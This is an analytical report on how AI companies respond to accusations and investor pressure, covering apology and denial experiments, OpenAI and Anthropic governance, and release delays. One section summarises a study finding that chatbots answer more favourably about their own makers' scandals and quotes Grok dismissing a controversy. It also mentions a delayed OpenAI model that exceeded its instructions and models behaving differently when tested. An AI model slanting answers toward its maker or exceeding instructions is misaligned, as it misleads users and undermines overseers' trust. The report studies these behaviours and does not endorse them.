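A company accused of breaking a promise has to decide whether to reply, and a clumsy reply can do more harm than the accusation. Researchers have tested some of the options in experiments, mostly with invented people and companies, and the results partly contradict the usual advice to admit fault and apologise.

### The available responses

AI companies have used all of the main responses in disputes described earlier:

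| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Silence | xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework and did not mention it on its official channels |
| Denial | Google told British parliamentarians that it was keeping its safety commitments |
| Correction | Altman walked back Friar's suggestion of a government "backstop" |
| Apology | Amodei apologised for the tone of his leaked memo |
| Change of conduct | OpenAI added a ban on domestic surveillance of US citizens to its Pentagon contract |

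The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed the best-known guide to choosing a response, situational crisis communication theory. It starts from the idea that people look for someone to blame when something goes wrong. The more they blame a company, the angrier they become and the more its reputation suffers.

Coombs sorts crises by how much blame they usually bring. People hardly blame a company for false rumours about it, blame it a little for unforeseeable technical faults, and blame it heavily for avoidable mistakes and deliberate misconduct. Coombs advises companies to deny false rumours, explain accidents, and apologise or pay compensation when they are seriously at fault. A company that has had similar crises before, or has a history of treating people badly, should respond as if the crisis were one level more serious. A lab with a long record of faults might therefore need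 to apologise for one that a new lab could simply explain.

In every case, before the company thinks about its reputation, it should tell people how to protect themselves and show concern for anyone it has harmed.

Coombs does not recommend apologising for everything. In his research, a full apology for an accident protected a company's reputation no better than an explanation with an expression of concern, and apologies tend to be more expensive. An excessive apology can also make people think the problem is worse than they had realised.

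### Apology and denial in experiments

The advice to apologise for deliberate wrongdoing conflicts with the results of two experiments in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004). Business students imagined they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. In it, the recruiter says that the candidate's former colleagues accuse her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version they blame her poor knowledge of the tax rules (a failure of competence), and in the other they say she did it on purpose (a failure of integrity). The candidate either accepts responsibility and apologises, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

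The first experiment had 200 participants, who never learned whether the accusation was true. The second had 444, who also read an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation and what participants learned | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Willingness to hire after apology | Willingness to hire after denial |
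| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incompetence, truth unknown | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, truth unknown | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When participants did not know whether an accusation was true, apologising worked better for accusations of incompetence and denial worked better for accusations of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this with the same asymmetry that makes broken promises so damaging. Apologising for a mistake does little harm and promises improvement, whereas apologising for dishonesty confirms the act that damages trust.

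Kim and colleagues worried that this rewards liars. Participants thought a candidate guilty of dishonesty had similarly little integrity whether she had falsely denied it or apologised, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied. An innocent candidate who apologised for dishonesty also did badly, even after the ruling cleared her.

Neither response fully repaired the damage. In a pilot study with other students, the accusation of dishonesty had cut the candidate's integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. In the main experiment, the candidate who denied the accusation scored 4.39.

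A more recent study also found that apologising for a mistake works better than denying it. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, used a similar interview with 204 Swiss employees instead of students. The candidate had sent her whole department an email containing sensitive information that was meant only for her supervisor. Participants trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied the accusation and blamed unclear instructions. When they later read something good about her, their opinion rose by about as much in both groups, so the gap between the groups remained.

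Most earlier studies of corporate crises had favoured apology. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, suspected this was because those studies mostly dealt with accidents. They gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles about a fictitious energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. Some students read that the allegations were unproven, and others that hidden-camera footage showed an official taking a bribe. The company then either denied the accusations or admitted them and apologised.

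Fuoli and colleagues found that participants rated a company's integrity higher after a denial than after an apology, even when the evidence against it was strong, the opposite of what the researchers expected. With weak evidence, the average rating out of 7 was 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. With strong evidence, which included footage, the ratings were 3.16 and 2.43. Strong evidence did remove denial's advantage in participants' willingness to rely on the company. Those scores were 2.61 after a denial and 2.46 after an apology, too close to tell apart.

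All of these ratings are below the midpoint of the scale, so denial only made opinion of the company less negative. The experiment also measured opinion within minutes, whereas a real company would face further reporting and perhaps a trial. Kim's second experiment suggests that a company caught lying can lose business, and Fuoli and colleagues describe the advantage of denial as short-term.

The job interview experiments used the same tax return in both versions and changed only the explanation for it. Disputes about AI companies also often depend on how people explain what happened. A failed forecast may show poor judgement or an attempt to impress investors. OpenAI conceded that its original Pentagon deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". People readily forgive sloppiness after an apology, but opportunism raises doubts about integrity, which an apology may confirm.

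### Why silence can look like guilt

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why people should treat silence as bad news when the silent party could have proved something good. Suppose five labs have tested their models for a particular danger and received safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each lab can publish its score or keep it private, but cannot falsify it.

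If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume a score of 3 for each. The labs with 4 and 5 would then publish to show they were above average. The remaining silent labs would average 2, so the lab with 3 would publish as well, followed by the lab with 2. The lab with 1 would gain nothing by publishing, but outsiders could infer its score from its silence.

This works only if outsiders know that the labs have results and can check what they publish, and if publishing does not hurt the lab. Suppose instead that publishing helps rivals, and that this is as bad for a lab as losing 0.8 points. The labs with 3, 4 and 5 still publish. The lab with 2 does not, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 1.2, while outsiders assume 1.5 for a silent lab. Outsiders can then no longer tell the two worst labs apart.

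OpenAI's failure to disclose how much computing power its superalignment team received fits the basic argument fairly well. OpenAI must know the figure, and one old number would be of little use to competitors. If the figure were flattering, OpenAI would have had reason to publish it. Anthropic's redactions from METR's study are closer to the example in which publishing helps rivals. Readers have some reason to be suspicious of the redactions, but they can't conclude that the hidden evidence is embarrassing.

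Real people may not be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin describe laboratory games in which players with poor results often hid them, and the other players underestimated how bad the hidden results were. This may help explain why companies so often stay silent. Few Grok users, for instance, will have noticed that xAI missed its deadline.

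An explicit refusal to answer is harder to overlook. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) repeated the accountant experiment with 102 business students and added a version in which the candidate declined to say whether the accusation was true, because she thought the details should stay confidential. After an accusation of incompetence, her integrity rating was 4.98 if she apologised, 4.21 if she denied it and 4.17 if she refused to answer. After an accusation of dishonesty, participants rated their willingness to hire her at 4.29 if she denied it, 3.29 if she refused to answer and 3.06 if she apologised.

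Ferrin and colleagues conclude that refusing to answer combines the weaknesses of the other responses, because it neither rejects guilt nor promises improvement. A second experiment in another country supported this conclusion. However, each version in the first experiment had fewer than 20 participants, and half the differences between refusal and the better response were not statistically significant. Refusal also did better than apology when the accusation was dishonesty. Participants rated the candidate's integrity 3.57 if she refused to answer and 2.22 if she apologised. A guilty person who does not want to lie may therefore have a selfish reason to say "no comment".

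### Reasons not to answer

A reply can spread an accusation to people who had never heard it. Suppose the accusation lowers trust by 6 points among the people who hear it, and a good reply restores 4 of those points. If 10% of the public has heard the accusation, average trust falls by 0.6 points. The reply cuts that loss to 0.2 points, but anyone who first learns of the accusation from the reply ends up 2 points less trusting than before. If the reply takes the accusation to another 20% of the public, the total loss is 0.6 points, the same as if the company had not replied.

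These numbers are invented, but the danger is real for a leader like Amodei, whom half of Americans did not know in April 2026. An apology can also help people who are suing the company. Securities law limits what leaders may say around a share sale.

Replies can also look self-serving. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that executives treat public anger as a problem of "trust" that better messaging can solve, when people are angry about issues such as data centres and the concentration of power. Wilkins's main example is Zuckerberg, who published a 6,500-word essay on AI's benefits in the summer of 2026 and called it surprising that many AI developers' discourse was "so filled with doom". Wilkins is openly hostile to the industry, but he has a point, since an essay cannot lower people's electricity bills.

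Silence is most defensible when few people have heard the accusation, or when the company does not yet know the facts. A hasty denial or apology may later prove false, and experiments suggest that people punish companies for either mistake. A reply makes more sense once an accusation has reached the people whose trust the company needs, especially if the company can publish information they can check.

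A company should deny only false accusations. An apology suits an honest mistake, but after deliberate wrongdoing it is weak on its own, and the company should also change what it does. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite research that found responses seem more sincere when they refer to changes in procedure. Such changes are also closer to a costly signal than words, because they take effort and outsiders can sometimes verify them.

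### Altman after the attack on his home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. A few days earlier, *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation in which former colleagues questioned his honesty. Altman responded to both the attack and the article in a blog post on the evening of the attack.

Altman called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He also admitted that he was conflict-averse and had handled himself badly in his dispute with OpenAI's previous board, which briefly dismissed him in November 2023. He apologised to people he had hurt and asked for a calmer debate about AI.

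Altman was the victim of the attack, and in Coombs's theory a victim can fairly ask for sympathy. But the investigation was a separate matter, and its central charge was dishonesty. Altman did not answer that charge and instead conceded faults of temperament, such as avoiding conflict. People can forgive that weakness and expect someone to work on it, so this may have been the most effective kind of apology available to him, whether or not he planned it.

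Linking the article to the attack was riskier. It could discourage violent language, but it could also make legitimate reporting look dangerous, and Altman offered no evidence that the attacker had acted because of the article. The post is easy to sympathise with as a reaction to a frightening night, but it announced no change in how OpenAI is run or how its board supervises him, so it gave sceptics no new reason to trust him.

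### Amodei's concession about broken promises

On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said that most people think it is deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work instead.

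This was a frank admission to make a few months before selling shares whose price depended on what AI would do in the future. But it was also an easy one, because Amodei shared the blame with the whole industry and, by saying "yet", presented a failure as a delay. Slow progress is a matter of ability, and people forgive failures of ability more easily than dishonesty.

Dario Amodei rejected the criticism aimed most directly at him, that his warnings had frightened the public. He denied that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative" and pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his optimistic 2024 essay. The essay shows that he has talked about benefits as well as dangers, but not which message most people heard.

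In his post, Amodei did not commit Anthropic to anything, give a date for a medical breakthrough or say what the company would do if none came. An OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly produce advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She thought people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with power. Anthropic could have acted on several of these without waiting for a medical breakthrough.

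### Amodei's denial of the Axios report

Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* on 25 November 2026, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The article reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's earlier remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

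Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished governing a society from completing a task. His examples of tasks that AI could do independently included driving cars, designing cancer drugs and building software, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*. He argued that decisions about society would not become legitimate just because an AI made them more efficiently or safely. Axios stood by its report.

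Axios and Amodei could both be right, since Axios had described the views of some employees and Amodei denied holding such a view himself. His distinction also fits his earlier remarks, because driving a car involves life-critical decisions but not governing anyone. He conceded nothing, and Anthropic announced no change, though it said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

If the suggestion about Amodei's own views was false, he was right to deny it, because apologizing would have confirmed an accusation about his values. But nobody can check what he privately wants, so the denial gave people little reason to believe him. It would have been more persuasive if he had also said whether the report was right about his staff.

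His answer did not address a related worry that Wang, Meta's head of AI, had raised three days earlier. Wang feared that people might lose the ability to steer systems that build their own successors, even if nobody chose to give up control. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic's own prospectus describes successive models speeding each other up in a "closed loop". Keeping political authority in human hands does not prevent that loss of control. Wang also had his own interests as a competitor of Anthropic, and his warning applies equally to Meta.

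### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws.

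Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Of the four responses, only this one included a promise to make a specific change. Outsiders can easily check that promise by comparing the new wording with the leaked version.

However, the concession covered only careless drafting, not the rules on evaluators or the high bar for blocking a model. Critics might reasonably suspect that Anthropic was asking for stronger regulation in public than in private, and better wording on state laws would not settle that question of integrity. Publishing the bill before circulating it would have done more to prevent the suspicion, and would have earned Anthropic credit for openness that it could not get after a leak.

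No poll or experiment appears to have measured how any of these four responses affected public opinion. Ordinary polls can't isolate the effect because they are too infrequent and too many other things happened in the same weeks. Anthropic's share price rose soon after Amodei's denial, but index funds were buying the shares at the time. A proper test would show one group the accusation alone and another group the accusation with the reply, then compare how much each group trusts the speaker.

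### Chatbot answers about their makers' controversies

A chatbot's answer to a question about a scandal at the company that made it may also work as a reply to criticism, even if nobody at the company wrote or approved it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether such answers favour the maker. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies, mainly from the *New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News, and asked 21 models from the same companies about them. They used 25 different requests, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were to the company in the story.

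A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because some models are more positive than others and some scandals are milder. Suppose a company's models score 3.4 on its own scandals and 3.0 on everyone else's. If other companies' models score 3.1 and 3.0 on the same two sets of stories, the milder scandals explain 0.1 of the 0.4-point gap. The other 0.3 suggests favouritism. Finke and Casper used a statistical model to adjust in this way for every model, story, request and judge. They publicly registered the main method before running the experiment, which made it harder to choose one that would give a striking result.

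On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means that a model is as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95% confidence interval | Clear evidence of an effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | Yes |
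| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | No |

The effect is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user probably wouldn't notice OpenAI's effect in a single conversation, but it could matter across millions. The result is most awkward for xAI, which advertises Grok as "truth-seeking". In one example, a user asked how to respond to news that Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 recommended "No changes needed" and praised xAI's transparency.

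Claude questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of cases when it was about Anthropic and 9% when it was about another company. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the only models that sometimes told users about their connection to the company in the story and advised scepticism for that reason. In one case, Opus 4.7 cited a conflict of interest and declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic.

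The experiment cannot show why the favouritism occurs. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the favouritism by accident, for example by training them on text written by its own employees. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model could develop the tendency by itself to protect its own position. They point out that Anthropic, in its published guidelines, asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation through Claude's own actions. The second instruction could encourage favouritism, though it concerns Claude's conduct and does not ask Claude to defend the company against bad news.

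For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model showed the least favouritism. That may be progress, but most of the differences between models from the same company were small enough to be due to chance. Newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on few stories, and the researchers had to add most of the Alibaba stories by hand.

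Finke and Casper did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion of the companies. They suggest that journalists and researchers working on political subjects use models from more than one company, or not use models at all.

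## Whether to yield to investors and competitors

Investors and customers are harder for an AI company to ignore than a hostile columnist, because investors pay for its computers and customers might switch to a rival. Both groups usually want better models soon, but the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say they will wait when safety requires it.

### How the pressure reaches a company

The first pressure is the need for money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The listing brought in $81.3 billion and a private share sale another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if Anthropic kept all the proceeds, its cash would cover less than a third of the commitments. The rest has to come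 from sales or new investors.

A short delay should do little damage to a listed company's share price if it only postpones income. If a company receives all its future profits three months late and investors discount future money at 15% a year, the company is worth about 3.4% less, or roughly $50 billion for Anthropic at its offer price. If a tenth of the business also moves to a rival for good, the loss is about 13%. Investors therefore have more reason to worry about losing business to competitors than about the delay.

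Many employees have the same worry because they own shares. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity. If that includes the seven founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, the others have about $17 million each on average, and a 13% fall would cost each of them over $2 million. They could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that stakes this large could influence how staff approach safety decisions.

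Rivals' releases add to the pressure. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considered slow by its standards. He blamed this partly on unpopular Claude models and on OpenAI's impressive Astra. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their own successors. If so, competition pushes Anthropic hardest towards the kind of research that it treats as a danger in its own acceleration threshold.

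### OpenAI and the "backstop"

OpenAI faced questions from investors long before it had any plans to go public. Around the start of November 2025, Brad Gerstner, whose firm owned OpenAI shares, asked Altman on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman answered that revenue was well above $13 billion and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Semafor's columnist thought Altman got "huffy" over an obvious question.

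On Wednesday 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that OpenAI was looking for funding from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources. When the interviewer asked what she meant, she mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing", according to Tom's Hardware. Under a guarantee like this, taxpayers would repay lenders if OpenAI could not, so lenders would accept lower interest.

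Late that evening, Friar corrected herself on LinkedIn, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said of the leading AI companies, "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to ITPro. On Friday officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

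Friar's correction changed more than one word, since she had also asked for a "guarantee". Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quoted both her original remark about financing and her later version about government and business both helping to build American industry. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, treated the remark as a blunder and thought a bailout unlikely, because no technology company is too big to fail. Senator Elizabeth Warren, however, wrote to Altman that she was concerned OpenAI was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees".

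Altman's post also gave Gerstner a much better answer than he had received on the podcast. Altman expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030, and he spread the $1.4 trillion over about eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue he expected at the end of 2025, so the plan depended heavily on his growth forecast. Publishing the forecast at least let investors debate it, and OpenAI would have lost nothing if Altman had given these figures on the podcast.

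The episode's effect on share prices is unknown. By December, Oracle and the computing provider CoreWeave had together lost $400 billion in market value since mid-October, or about 40%, according to Semafor. But the falls began about three weeks before Friar spoke. Investors were already questioning the pace of AI spending, and CoreWeave had construction delays that its chief executive described incorrectly on an earnings call. If such shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 25% over 40 trading days.

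### OpenAI's delayed model

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026. On 18 August it announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, according to TechSpot.

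On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to give up on a task, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

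OpenAI presumably lost sales to competitors by giving up a planned release, so the delay is a costly signal. But businesses don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so the delay may also have been good commercial judgement. OpenAI also announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when looking responsible was useful. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but not when OpenAI would have released it under looser rules.

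OpenAI had no public share price to protect when it made this decision. If it had been listed, the announcement might have reduced its market value by billions that morning, and Altman would have known of that risk beforehand.

### Amodei's promise on listing day

Amodei made his own promise at the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added that it would not give in to business or political pressure.

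Buyers of the shares can't complain that he hid this intention. But he named no threshold, date or outside judge, and Anthropic would decide what is "necessary". A court would probably find the promise too vague to enforce. The promise also sounds more absolute than Anthropic's written policies, which dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally in February.

*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) describes a television interview that day in which Amodei was a little more specific. He compared AI progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200. He said Anthropic had chosen 90 and was using the spare capacity to build its models properly. Taken literally, 90 is one and a half times the old speed. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would correspond to 120, though METR thought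 1.3 times was also possible. Amodei's speeds were only an analogy, but if Anthropic published a figure for the pace it had chosen, outsiders could check whether it was keeping to it.

### Who controls Anthropic

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance profit against its public purpose. It also divides votes very unevenly among five classes of shares. The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

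| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors | No |
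| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Two people told The Information that Anthropic wanted the extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders.

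The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

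Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors each year. For now, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a controlled company, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

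### Who could overrule a delay

Suppose Dario Amodei infuriated investors by holding back a model for three months of extra tests. They could sell their shares but not vote him out. Delaware law also lets holders of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance their duties. But courts generally defer to informed, disinterested decisions, so a suit over a three-month safety delay would probably fail. The directors chosen by the trust could help dismiss him, but they would have little reason to punish caution.

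The harder case is when Amodei wants to release a model and the trustees want to wait. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But on the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic gives the trust the power to elect and remove directors, and Frazier had seen no explicit rule that release decisions must go to the board. The trustees would therefore need directors willing to overrule the chief executive, and might have to replace some of them first, by which time the model could already be in use.

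A vacancy on the board could also matter. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, before the listing. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six directors, and the chief executive could break ties.

NPR reports that the founders could dissolve the trust if all seven of them and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights consented. Tallarita fears that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. A single founder could block the dissolution, but this is a safeguard only if the founders disagree about safety. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check all the terms.

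OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger powers on paper. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Management still ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, which senior management can approve or reject. Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If he wanted to wait and investors did not, they could not replace the board that employs him, because only the nonprofit's directors can do that. If he wanted to release a model too early, the committee could stop him, provided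 it found out in time and was willing to act.

Many of the people who would have to act sit on both the nonprofit and commercial boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two OpenAI directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

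OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on a board's formal powers. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", it had the legal right to do so. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dispute came from a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. But a board that tried to stop a profitable release could face the same opposition from employees and investors, with far more money at stake.

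The other labs have no comparable body to defend a decision to wait. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Musk does at SpaceX, so each could delay or rush out a model as he liked. Hassabis has less freedom, because Google's chief executive could overrule him.

### Is it good to insulate leaders from shareholders?

Insulation makes a promise to wait more credible, because a sincere promise is worth little if shareholders can replace the person who made it. But it also protects leaders who were never sincere, and those who are merely wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a leader would choose to wait when waiting is necessary, *q* the probability that shareholders would overrule that choice, and *r* the probability that they would force a reluctant leader to wait. Then:

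probability of a delay = *p* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*

With invented values of 60% for *p*, 40% for *q* and 10% for *r*, a necessary delay happens 40% of the time. If shareholders have no power, *q* and *r* are zero and the figure rises to 60%. But if the leader would choose to wait only 20% of the time, removing shareholders' power makes no difference, and if the leader would wait even less often, it makes a necessary delay less likely. The case for founder control therefore depends on how much one trusts the founders to delay when necessary.

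Shareholders will not always prefer speed. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company would lose far more from an AI disaster than it could gain from one lab's early release. But Anthropic's structure limits shareholders' power to demand caution as well as speed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly objects that the structure may protect long-term research but leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group.

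The founders' votes are also weak evidence of good intentions, because a selfish founder would want them too. The trust is better evidence, since the founders gave up the right to choose most of the board, though they kept a way to take it back. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity would reduce what they gain from a higher share price. But the pledge is voluntary, and each founder would still have about $4 billion at the offer price.

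In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, but any discount wasn't enough to prevent the record share sale. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, suggest that buyers of technology shares have generally done well despite accepting fewer votes. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. This doesn't prove that founder control improves companies, because founders of the most promising companies are best able to demand it.

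Market pressure can stop a leader from wasting money on a bad idea. In October 2022 Gerstner, who later questioned Altman, published a letter urging Meta to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day that week, and two weeks later Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs. Shareholders could not outvote him, but he still had reason to care about the share price. Market pressure works much less well for safety, because investors see the cost of a delay at once, but company accounts don't show the disasters it prevented.

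This suggests that leaders should give investors the information they ask for but resist requests for an earlier release date. Gerstner's question to Altman deserved a proper answer, which would not have required OpenAI to build anything faster.

### Staying competitive in order to have influence

Founders' voting control doesn't stop customers from leaving, so even a company fully insulated from investors has to decide how closely to follow its rivals. Amodei thinks a careful company has to succeed commercially to influence the others. In his September essay, which NPR quotes, he argued that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast was reckless. He called Anthropic's course "a middle way".

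Some evidence suggests that a leading lab can influence the others. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months. The British government had also been pressing companies for such policies, so Anthropic's influence can't be the whole explanation.

A problem with the argument is that it doesn't specify when a company should use its influence even if doing so weakens its position. If Anthropic must stay near the front, it has an equally strong reason to match each rival release, and its rivals can reason in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI allows itself to relax its own requirements in response to a rival's unsafe release. If every lab adopted that rule, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them.

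A company could answer this objection by saying beforehand how far it would let itself fall behind, and for what reasons. OpenAI's experience is mildly encouraging, since it shelved a model in September and was selling a replacement in November, but one short delay can't show what would happen to a lab that waited a year.

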